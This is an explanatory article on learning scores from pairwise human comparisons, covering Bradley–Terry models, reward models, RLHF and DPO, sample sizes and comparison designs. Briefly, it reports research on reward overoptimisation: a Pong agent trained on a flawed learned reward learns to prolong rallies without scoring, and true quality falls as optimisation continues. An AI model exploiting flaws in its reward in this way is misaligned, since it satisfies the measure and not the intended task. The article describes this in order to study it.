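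Searching directly for the table with the fewest factors is computationally very hard. The researchers therefore maximise the likelihood minus a penalty on the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the table. The penalty pushes most of these values to zero, so the resulting table has few factors. Standard methods can find the optimum.

This approach can combine comparisons from separate categories. People can't sensibly say whether they prefer a car or a phone, but their choices between cars may reveal a taste for expensive brands that also affects their choice of phone. In simulations with 360 evaluators and 360 items, as the researchers split the items into more categories, the error grew when they fitted each category separately but stayed roughly constant when they fitted all the categories together.

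*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* tested its low-rank model on 250,320 real answers to questions about which of two dishes was more like a third. The model predicted held-out answers better than a single list of scores or an unrestricted table, especially with little training data. The table's rows stood for dishes rather than people, so the test supports the low-rank assumption but doesn't show how well the model captures differences between people.

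When someone has not answered any questions, their tastes can't be estimated, so the forecast is based on the population average or on known details such as their age or language. A few answers can then move the forecast away from the average, much as direct comparisons between two items move the forecast for that pair away from the one given by the pooled scores.

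## How do AI systems learn from human comparisons?

A chatbot's language model writes a new response to almost every prompt (the user's question or instruction), and no evaluator has compared that response with any other. Developers who want to train the model on human preferences therefore need to predict which responses people would choose. They do this with a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The reward model learns its scores by predicting human choices, but developers use them as latent scores when they train the language model, so the scores must be safe to maximise as well as good at predicting choices.

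### Fitting a reward model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same prompt usually differ. Developers sample two responses, show both to an evaluator and record the choice. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the evaluator prefers y1 to y2 as

σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

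−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

Training minimises the log loss of the network's forecasts of human choices, which is maximum likelihood estimation. If one response scores one unit higher than the other, the network gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the evaluator chooses that response and 1.31 if the evaluator chooses the other. As in Elo's update, a surprising choice changes the two scores more than an expected one. But training changes the scores by adjusting the network's parameters, so the scores of similar responses change too.

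Without a function shared across responses, a reward model would have too little data to score each one. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward models with Chatbot Arena, where users' votes rank whole AI models. The Arena data it cites has more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, so each model appears in over 26,000 on average. A response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one. If each response had its own separate score, that score could then be compared only with the score of the other response in its pair. Fang and colleagues describe the reward model as a Bradley–Terry model in which one shared function replaces the separate scores. This lets it predict comparisons between unseen responses.

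Sun and colleagues prove that such a network's forecasts approach the true win probabilities as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the true score varies smoothly with a numerical summary of the text and that evaluators see few pairs of very unequal quality. They also interpret the random error in the Bradley–Terry model as differences between evaluators' personal biases. On this reading, the win probability is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers a given text, and each evaluator may be perfectly consistent.

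The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 for a recipe and 2 for a poem doesn't show that the recipe is better.

### Training against the score

Developers usually start from a language model that they have already trained to imitate good responses. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that this starting model gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the probability after further training. The aim is to maximise the average over prompts of

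(average score of responses drawn from π) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

The second term penalises departures from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models are identical, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

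The best possible solution has a simple formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, take logarithms and solve for the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective for a single prompt gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

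Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting model gives each of them half the time, and evaluators prefer the first 60% of the time. The gap in scores is log 1.5, or 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model gives the first response 60% of the time, matching the evaluators. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first response 98% of the time. Favouring the first response this strongly is desirable if the 40% of choices for the second were mistakes, but if they came from people who want something else, those people will almost never get it.

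### The first systems

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to simulated robots and Atari games, before it was used for chatbots. Evaluators watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

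They did not report how often evaluators agreed. Instead, they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so the predicted probability of any choice cannot exceed 95%.

Christiano and colleagues found that people had to keep comparing clips of the system's behavior throughout training. When they used only comparisons from the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the task. In Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies became extremely long. The early clips contained little play of this kind, so people had little chance to mark it as bad.

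Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to a general-purpose language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine responses and supplied 6 to 36 pairs, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so the team processed all the pairs from a prompt at once. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, later proved that, under the Plackett–Luce model, fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates in large samples than splitting them into pairs.

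The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Members of a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Direct preference optimisation

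RLHF needs a reward model, a reinforcement learning algorithm and a constant supply of new responses to score. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective can do without all three. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the equation that expresses the score through the best language model:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

On its own this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

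p(y1, y2) = σ(β log(π*(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π*(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x))).

This is where the reward model disappears. The right-hand side contains only the probabilities that two language models give to the responses, so developers can put the model they are training in place of π* and fit it to the comparisons directly, by minimising the average of

−log σ(β log(π(winner|x)/π_ref(winner|x)) − β log(π(loser|x)/π_ref(loser|x))).

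In the example with two responses and a 60–40 split, this loss is lowest when β times the change in the log odds equals log 1.5. With β = 0.1, the odds must rise to about 58 to 1, as in RLHF.

Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The step is proportional to the probability the current model assigns to the wrong outcome, so pairs it already orders correctly and confidently have little effect. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. With the weighting, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising text and holding single-turn conversations, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives simpler implementation and more stable training as DPO's main attractions.

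DPO also has drawbacks. Sun and colleagues point out that the lack of a separate reward model makes it hard to generate many responses and pick the best one when the system is in use. They also cite Azar and colleagues' objection that DPO can overfit when the recorded preferences are deterministic. If evaluators compared each pair only once, the winner won every comparison with the loser, so the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, as it is for an undefeated chess player. A flexible enough model can keep reducing the loss by pushing the loser's probability towards zero, and no positive value of β prevents this.

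### Is the Bradley–Terry model necessary?

A developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score needs only their order. Any function that rises with the true score selects the same response. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency and argue that it is the proper aim of a reward model. (Nash learning from human feedback departs further from Bradley–Terry, by giving up the single score.)

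A simpler method splits each comparison into two examples, with one response labelled "won" and the other "lost". Any standard classifier can then be trained to predict the label from one response alone, and the predicted log odds of winning are used as that response's score. The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a typical opponent, which is close to a Borda score.

Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each meets the other two equally often. Their overall chances of winning are 81%, 50% and 19%, which correspond to log odds of 1.42, 0 and −1.42. The order is right, but the gaps are about 40% too large. The order could also be wrong if some responses faced much stronger opponents than others, which is the same reason counting wins fails in an unbalanced tournament.

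Sun and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They generated the labels from an existing reward model's scores, which they treated as the truth, and made errors more likely when two scores were close. The test was to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance declined less as errors increased.

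Human data are probably on the noisier side of that line. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If each pair they saw had a right answer, and they erred independently and at most half the time on any pair, then between 16% and 27% of their labels were wrong.

The case for classifiers is weaker in reinforcement learning, because the formula for π* uses the size of the gaps between scores. Increasing every gap by the same 40% is equivalent to using a smaller β, which developers can correct, but increasing the gaps by different proportions changes which responses the trained model favours and by how much. The best-of-500 test could not reveal these uneven changes.

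The same study tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. In the simulations, these produced better reward models than comparisons between responses to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar in quality. Two random responses from one model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so evaluators make many mistakes when comparing them, while responses to different prompts tend to differ more. Comparisons across prompts would also connect separate parts of the comparison graph.

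It is much less clear whether this would work with people. The simulated evaluator already had a score for every response on a single scale, but a person asked whether a decent poem is better than a mediocre explanation of tax law may have no stable answer. Standard DPO could not use such comparisons either, because Z(x) differs between prompts and no longer cancels.

### Reward models beside human evaluators

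Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a prediction as half right when the model gives both responses the same score. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by evaluators whose comparisons were in the training data, and 69.6% of choices by other evaluators.

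The first figure is almost the same as the contractors' agreement rate, but the model may still have had room to improve. If the two figures come from similar pairs, 72.6% agreement is compatible with a best possible accuracy of anywhere from 73% to 84%, so the model could have been close to the best possible accuracy or 11 points below it.

More data has not obviously closed the gap between reward models' predictions and human choices. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained on more than five million human choices. They fitted a statistical model of AI systems' abilities to its scores, and this model picked the same winner as the reward model in 68% to 81% of clear-cut pairs, depending on the subject. They describe the reward model's agreement with held-out human choices as comparable. Both accuracy figures from 2022 fall within that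 range, although the responses are now much better and probably harder to tell apart.

A publicly available reward model agreed with held-out human choices less often than the other reward model did, and which one is used matters for some purposes. Li and colleagues ranked 18 AI models on everyday requests with each reward model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

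*IsoVRBench* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing people and nine video reward models on the same pairs. The videos in each pair differ by a deliberate change, such as making one with fewer generation steps. People beat the best reward model on every type of change, but on two types their lead was within the margin of error for 45 pairs. The table shows those two types below the InstructGPT figures.

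| Comparisons | Reward model accuracy | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses, Ouyang and colleagues | 72.4% | agreed with one another 72.6% of the time |
| Videos, fewer generation steps, *IsoVRBench* | 80.5% (best of nine) | 84% correct |
| Videos, weaker generator, *IsoVRBench* | 89.6% (best of nine) | 98% correct |

People agreed much less when no video had a planted flaw. In 240 comparisons between the outputs of three trained video generators, two raters chose the same video 59.4% of the time. At that rate, the best possible accuracy in predicting a rater's choice is between 59% and 72%. A reward model with 70% accuracy would be excellent on these pairs but poor on pairs with planted flaws.

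Scores are less trustworthy for unfamiliar kinds of items. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings with those of EloEverything, a website where people vote between all kinds of things. The average Kendall correlation was 0.29, so on average a model's ranking and the website's put roughly 64% of pairs in the same order. Some of the difference may arise because voters saw pictures and other context, but the reward models also differed considerably from one another.

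### Why accuracy doesn't guarantee a good result

Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on a collected set of response pairs, but training searches for the responses that the model scores highest. Suppose 100 responses are equally good, and the model's scores for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will exceed that response's true quality by about 2.5 on average, or by about 3.2 if there are 1,000 responses. A reward model can therefore be right about most pairs and badly wrong about the few responses that training finds.

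Zhu and colleagues prove that more data does not always solve this problem. As comparisons accumulate, the maximum likelihood scores become accurate for the kinds of comparisons in the data. But in an example with four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the estimated scores can be far too high for responses that the data barely cover.

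Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to use the low end of each score's plausible range, so that a rarely compared response has to look very good to be chosen. In their example, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The KL penalty in RLHF is a cruder precaution of the same kind, since it keeps the language model close to the responses that evaluators have seen. The penalty doesn't remove the problem, and Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and others in which true quality first rose during optimisation and then fell.

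A reward model can also fail by giving plausible responses scores that are too similar. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training speed depends on how much the scores vary among responses that the language model is likely to produce. For example, if a reward model gives 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 to three plausible responses, in the right order, and −1 to gibberish that the language model never produces, its accuracy is perfect but training is very slow.

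"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that when a language model is trained on a reward model's scores, the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance of those scores to the power −1/3. If the standard deviation of the scores is ten times smaller, this minimum time is about 4.6 times longer. In a simplified setting, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters fitted the theory. In some of them, training on a reward model worked better than training on the true score because the reward model spread the responses' scores further apart. The variance also depends on which responses the language model tends to write, so a reward model that suits one language model may be a poor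 choice for another.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) measured how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to the language model trained with it. It used reward models built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Tulu, to train a language model with PPO. One reward model scored 68.7 on the benchmark and another 60.0, but the language models trained with them scored 59.8 and 60.1 on a set of other tests. Reward models built from a different starting model, or trained on different prompts, also did well on the benchmark and at picking the best of several responses, but they gave worse results with PPO. This suggests that matching the reward model to the language model and its prompts mattered more than a higher benchmark score.

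## How many comparisons are needed, and of which pairs?

The number of comparisons needed depends on their purpose. Estimating rough scores for 100 essays takes far fewer comparisons than finding their exact order, and finding the best ten usually takes a number in between. A poor choice of pairs can waste most of the evaluators' work. Below, n is the number of items and N is the total number of comparisons.

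### Connecting the items

Comparisons can place n items on one scale only if the comparison graph is connected, which takes at least n − 1 pairs. Picking pairs at random takes more, because some items go unpicked for a long time. Each random comparison misses a given item with probability 1 − 2/n, so after N comparisons the expected number of unpicked items is about n × exp(−2N/n), which falls to one when N = (n/2) log n. With 1,000 items, about 135 are still unpicked after 1,000 random comparisons, and it takes about 3,450 to bring the expected number down to one.

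This is why Negahban and colleagues say that any method needs on the order of n log n comparisons when the pairs are random. They also prove that Rank Centrality, their random-walk method, learns Bradley–Terry scores to any accuracy if the number of comparisons grows even slightly faster than that. The factor log n is needed because chance also decides how many opponents each item gets. Giving each of 1,000 items exactly three random opponents takes only 1,500 pairs, and the resulting graph is almost always connected.

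### How accurate are the scores?

In a well-connected graph, accuracy depends mainly on the number of comparisons per item. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the items are about equally good, the standard error of an item's score after k comparisons is about 2/√k, or 0.2 after 100 comparisons. Comparing each of 100 items 100 times takes 5,000 comparisons in total, because every comparison involves two items.

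Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a general version of this. Whichever pairs a researcher chooses in advance, the expected sum of squared errors for the hardest set of scores to estimate is at least a constant times n²/N. Maximum likelihood reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, if the comparison graph is well connected. The average squared error per item is then of order n/N.

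The constant grows without limit as the scores spread out, because a large gap shows up only in rare upsets. Negahban and colleagues' bound for Rank Centrality makes this explicit. If each item has about d random opponents and evaluators compare each pair m times, then with high probability

(distance between estimated and true strengths) / (length of the list of true strengths) ≤ constant × b^(5/2) × √(log n/(m × d)),

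where b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. For b = 10, the factor b^(5/2) is already 316, so nobody should use the formula to set a budget. It does give the right rate, since in simulations the error fell in proportion to 1/√m and 1/√d.

A small average error can hide one very wrong score, which may be enough to put a mediocre item at the top. Among 1,000 scores with standard errors of 0.2, the largest error is typically about 0.7. In general, the worst error is of order √(n log n/N), larger than the typical error by a factor of about √(log n). To find the top K items, a researcher needs the worst error to be less than half the gap between item K and item K + 1. The required number of comparisons is therefore of order

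n log n / gap².

*Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) shows that Rank Centrality keeps the largest error in any item's estimated strength as small as possible, up to a constant factor. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) proves that either Rank Centrality or maximum likelihood with a penalty is enough on its own to find the top K items with the fewest possible comparisons, up to a constant factor. Earlier work had needed to combine the two methods. The 2017 result assumes that pairs are chosen at random and that the ratio between the largest and smallest strengths has a fixed limit.

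### Chains, stars and bottlenecks

Which pairs are compared can matter as much as how many comparisons are collected. Suppose a researcher can collect 9,900 comparisons among 100 items of about equal quality. The table shows the standard error of the difference between two items' Bradley–Terry scores under five designs.

| Design | Pairs used | Comparisons per pair | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
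| Chain, each item compared with the next | 99 | 100 | 0.2 for neighbours, 2.0 for the two ends |
| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 2,451 | about 4 | 0.2 within a group, about 1.0 across |
| Star, every item compared with one central item | 99 | 100 | 0.2 with the centre, 0.28 otherwise |
| Ten random opponents for each item | 495–500 | about 20 | about 0.21 |
| Every pair | 4,950 | 2 | 0.2 |

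The chain and the star use the same number of pairs, but in the chain the gap between the two ends is the sum of 99 separately estimated gaps, so their errors add up. In the design with two groups, only about four comparisons provide information about how one group ranks relative to the other.

Shah and colleagues cover all these shapes with one formula. The sum of squared errors is at most a constant times

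n / (λ₂ × N),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, the graph's Laplacian, that records how often evaluators compare each pair. It is zero for a disconnected graph and close to zero when only a few comparisons hold the graph together. When evaluators compare every pair equally often, λ₂ is 2/(n − 1) and the bound is of order n²/N, the best possible. For a chain, λ₂ is of order 1/n³. The worst-case error then lies somewhere between n³/N and n⁴/N, so it is at least of order n times larger.

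A graph with a few random opponents per item has no bottlenecks and achieves the same n²/N as comparing every pair. It needs far fewer pairs, so it is the better choice when the number of comparisons is small. The star does equally well in theory, but it depends heavily on the central item. If that item is much better than the rest, most comparisons have predictable outcomes and provide little information. A comparison across a gap of three units provides less than a fifth as much information as one between equal items.

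### When counting wins is enough

Fitting a model may be unnecessary if every pair is equally likely to be compared. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest possible method, ranking items by their number of wins. They call it the Copeland method, but it counts individual wins and so estimates the Borda order. Let Δ be the difference in Borda score between item K and item K + 1, and let k be the expected number of comparisons per item. Counting wins finds exactly the right top K, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², if

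Δ ≥ 4 × √(log n/k).

If the 4 is replaced by 1/7, every method fails at least one time in seven on some set of win probabilities, even when the Bradley–Terry model is known to hold. Counting wins is therefore as good as any method in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

That constant puts the upper and lower bounds far apart. With 100 items and a Borda gap of 0.05, success is guaranteed with at least about 29,500 comparisons per item, and the impossibility result applies only below about 38. A rough calculation assuming normally distributed errors suggests that about 2,000 would be needed if the top 50 items all had one Borda score and the bottom 50 another.

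Ranking every item exactly takes many more comparisons, because every neighbouring pair must be told apart. If the Borda scores of 100 items are evenly spaced between 0.25 and 0.75, neighbours differ by about 0.005, which takes 100 times as many comparisons as a gap of 0.05. If up to four of the chosen K items may be wrong, the number of comparisons depends instead on the gap between items K − 4 and K + 5. In this example, that gap is nine times as wide as the gap between neighbours, so the required number falls by a factor of 81.

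In simulations with 500 items, Shah and Wainwright compared win counting with Spectral MLE, a method that combines a random walk with maximum likelihood. Both found the top 125 items perfectly when the data came from the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model. Spectral MLE often failed on other data, for example when the choices came from two groups of people with opposite preferences. It also took about 100,000 times as long to run as win counting. But the simulations defined the "top" items by Borda score, which is what win counting estimates, so the results are weaker evidence for win counting when the goal is a different order, such as the Kemeny ranking.

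These results differ from Negahban and colleagues' simulations, in which the error of simple win shares stopped shrinking, because the two designs choose pairs differently. Negahban and colleagues fixed a random set of pairs and compared only those pairs repeatedly, so an item with strong opponents faced them throughout. In Shah and Wainwright's design, every pair has a new chance of being chosen in each round, so differences in opponents' strength average out. A researcher who plans to count wins should therefore spread the comparisons over many pairs.

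### Margin and connectivity in training data for reward models

The usual comparison graph is of little help for reward models, since most responses appear in only one comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea to score functions such as neural networks. Suppose two candidate functions disagree about the responses that matter at test time. The data can separate them only if they also disagree about the pairs that evaluators compared. Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

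(average squared disagreement about score gaps in the compared pairs) / (variance of the disagreement over test responses),

taken over all pairs of candidate functions. For a plain list of scores it is equivalent to λ₂.

Accuracy also depends on the margin, the true difference in score between two responses. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. For any threshold t, accuracy is therefore at least the share of test pairs with a margin of t or more, minus a term proportional to 1/(t² × connectivity). Within limits, wide margins can make up for poor connectivity, and vice versa. In experiments on synthetic data, choosing pairs to increase connectivity improved accuracy when margins were large but had no effect when they were small.

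Pukdee and colleagues also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all four on prompts from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, and used another reward model to supply the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
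| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity helps explain why SHP beats the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. But there are only four datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and UltraFeedback benefits from being tested on its own kind of prompt.

### Choosing pairs as the results come in

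All the designs so far fix the pairs, or the rule for drawing them, in advance. An adaptive method uses earlier results to decide what to compare next. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses one that counts wins and puts a confidence interval around each item's Borda score. Once the interval shows which group an item belongs to, such as the top ten or the rest, the method stops making comparisons to place it.

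Choosing pairs adaptively saves more comparisons when the gaps between items are more uneven. Suppose the best of 100 items leads the runner-up by 0.02 in Borda score and all the others by 0.2. The number of comparisons an item needs is proportional to one over its gap squared, so each of the 98 weaker items needs only a hundredth as many as each of the top two. A fixed design has to compare every item as often as the top two, which takes about 34 times as many comparisons in total. If all the items are equally hard to place, adaptive choice saves little.

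Heckel and colleagues prove that this method needs no more comparisons than the best possible one, apart from logarithmic factors, and that it works for any win probabilities, including those with cycles. Assuming the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model reduces the number by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no win probability is close to zero. Roughly, this is because when every result is uncertain, a comparison gives about as much information about an item whoever the opponent is, so knowing the model hardly helps in choosing opponents.

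Models are still useful when the researcher can't choose the pairs, because they correct for some items having faced stronger opponents than others. The result also covers only models with a separate score for each item. Models that use the items' features gave Bergström and colleagues much faster learning on photographs of faces.

### Full rankings and single winners

Evaluators can also rank a whole set of items, or just name the best one. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, compare the two. They ask for a ranking that is accurate to a tolerance ε, meaning that it may misplace two items relative to each other only if their latent scores differ by less than ε. Their model adds independent random errors to the scores, as Thurstone did, and covers normal and Gumbel errors among others. If the variance of the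 errors is at most V, the number of answers needed is, apart from logarithmic factors, of order

V/ε² for full rankings, and V/(P × ε²) for winner-only answers,

where P is the probability that the item least likely to win is named the best. The researchers prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

With ten items, P is at most 1/10. If the weakest item wins one time in 100, winner-only answers take on the order of 100 times as many responses, because naming only the best item reveals almost nothing about the order of the worst ones. An earlier analysis by Saha and Gopalan found no such increase, but it measured mistakes by differences in strength, the exponential of the score. Items with scores of −5 and −6 have strengths of 0.007 and 0.002, so swapping them hardly counts as a mistake on that measure, although the first beats the second 73% of the time.

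A full ranking takes more effort than a single choice and provides less information than its number of pairs suggests. A ranking of ten items implies 45 pairwise results, but they all come from the same ten impressions. If the items are about equally good and the Plackett–Luce model holds, the ranking provides as much information about the scores as roughly 14 separate comparisons. Choosing only the best of the ten provides as much as about two.

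### Comparisons or ratings?

A researcher could also ask people to rate each item with a number, such as a mark out of 100. Ratings appear to contain more information, since a researcher can convert two ratings into a comparison but not the reverse. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using seven experiments, each with 100 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers rated each item, and others chose the item with the larger value from each pair. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons and counted the mistakes in both sets.

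| Task | Errors, comparisons | Errors, ratings | Median time, comparisons | Median time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
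| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Direct comparisons were more accurate in every task, so people evidently don't compare two things by first putting a number on each. The last column makes comparisons look a little better than they are, because pairing the items halves the number of answers. Sixteen distances, for example, make eight comparisons. Each distance comparison took about 10 seconds and each rating about 19, but for the piano notes both kinds of answer took about 13 seconds. Search results and taglines have no correct answer, so for them the table shows how often workers disagreed. Judging taglines is perhaps the closest of the seven tasks to judging a chatbot's writing, and there the advantage of comparisons was only two percentage points.

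Even if people make fewer mistakes when comparing items than when rating them, comparisons may not give better final scores, because each one gives only one of two answers. In theory, the error shrinks at the same rate for both methods as data accumulate, so the choice depends on how noisy each is. If two items are similar in quality, recording only which one got the higher rating keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information about the gap in quality. Comparisons can make up for that loss if they are sufficiently less noisy than ratings, but the 2014 paper's bounds are too loose to show exactly how much less noisy they must be. Its advice is to try both methods on a few items with known answers.

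The researchers did this for three tasks, estimating scores from five randomly chosen workers at a time and repeating the exercise 100 times.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

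Comparisons gave a better order than ratings in all three tasks. They gave clearly better scores only for distances, where ratings were far noisier. For spelling mistakes, the two methods performed almost equally well.

It may be best to collect both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) observe that ratings are quick to give but tend to bunch at the top of the scale, so two films rated ten out of ten can't be told apart. Their model, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score it learns from the data, so ratings and comparisons inform the same latent scores. With a fixed budget, combining the two beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the algorithm directed comparisons towards those items. This makes sense because quick ratings can rule out most items, leaving the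 comparisons for the close contests at the top. Their accuracy tests used synthetic data, so the size of the benefit with real evaluators is uncertain.

### Evaluators who don't look closely

The sample sizes above assume that a comparison is hard only when the two items are close. A comparison may also be hard because the difference is easy to miss, such as a false claim buried in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by writing the log odds of choosing one item over the other as

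η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in quality that a careful evaluator would see, β is the attention the evaluator pays to it, and η is a bias towards one answer, for instance because of its format. With no bias, a gap of 2 and attention of 0.1 give a win probability of 55%. So do a gap of 0.2 and full attention of 1. The Bradley–Terry model treats both pairs as nearly equal in quality.

When attention is low, the information in each judgement is proportional to β². Suppose we know that two items differ by 2 and want to identify the better one from an evaluator's choices, with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's bound, this takes at least two judgements at full attention and at least 82 at a tenth of it, and no number is enough at zero attention. If paying evaluators to spend twice as long doubles their attention, each judgement costs twice as much but provides about four times as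 much information.

If attention varies between pairs, it can also produce cycles in the data. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes comparing 32 AI models on Chatbot Arena. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and Xing acknowledges that it could also come from mixing different prompts and voters.

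More votes of the same kind can't show whether two items are close in quality or differ in a way that evaluators miss, because the votes depend only on the sum η + β × Δ. To find out, a researcher has to change how people judge, for example by giving some of them more time or a list of facts to check. If a 55–45 split then becomes 80–20, the first evaluators had missed a real difference.

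## Can one score per item describe what people choose?

If every item has one score, and a larger gap in scores always means a higher win probability, then some combinations of win probabilities are impossible. Psychologists and economists describe these limits in terms of transitivity. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z. People don't always make the same choice twice, so researchers use versions of this condition that apply to probabilities.

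### Weak and strong transitivity

Suppose p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z) are both at least one half. Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(X, Z) to be at least one half too, which rules out cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(X, Z) to be at least the larger of p(X, Y) and p(Y, Z).

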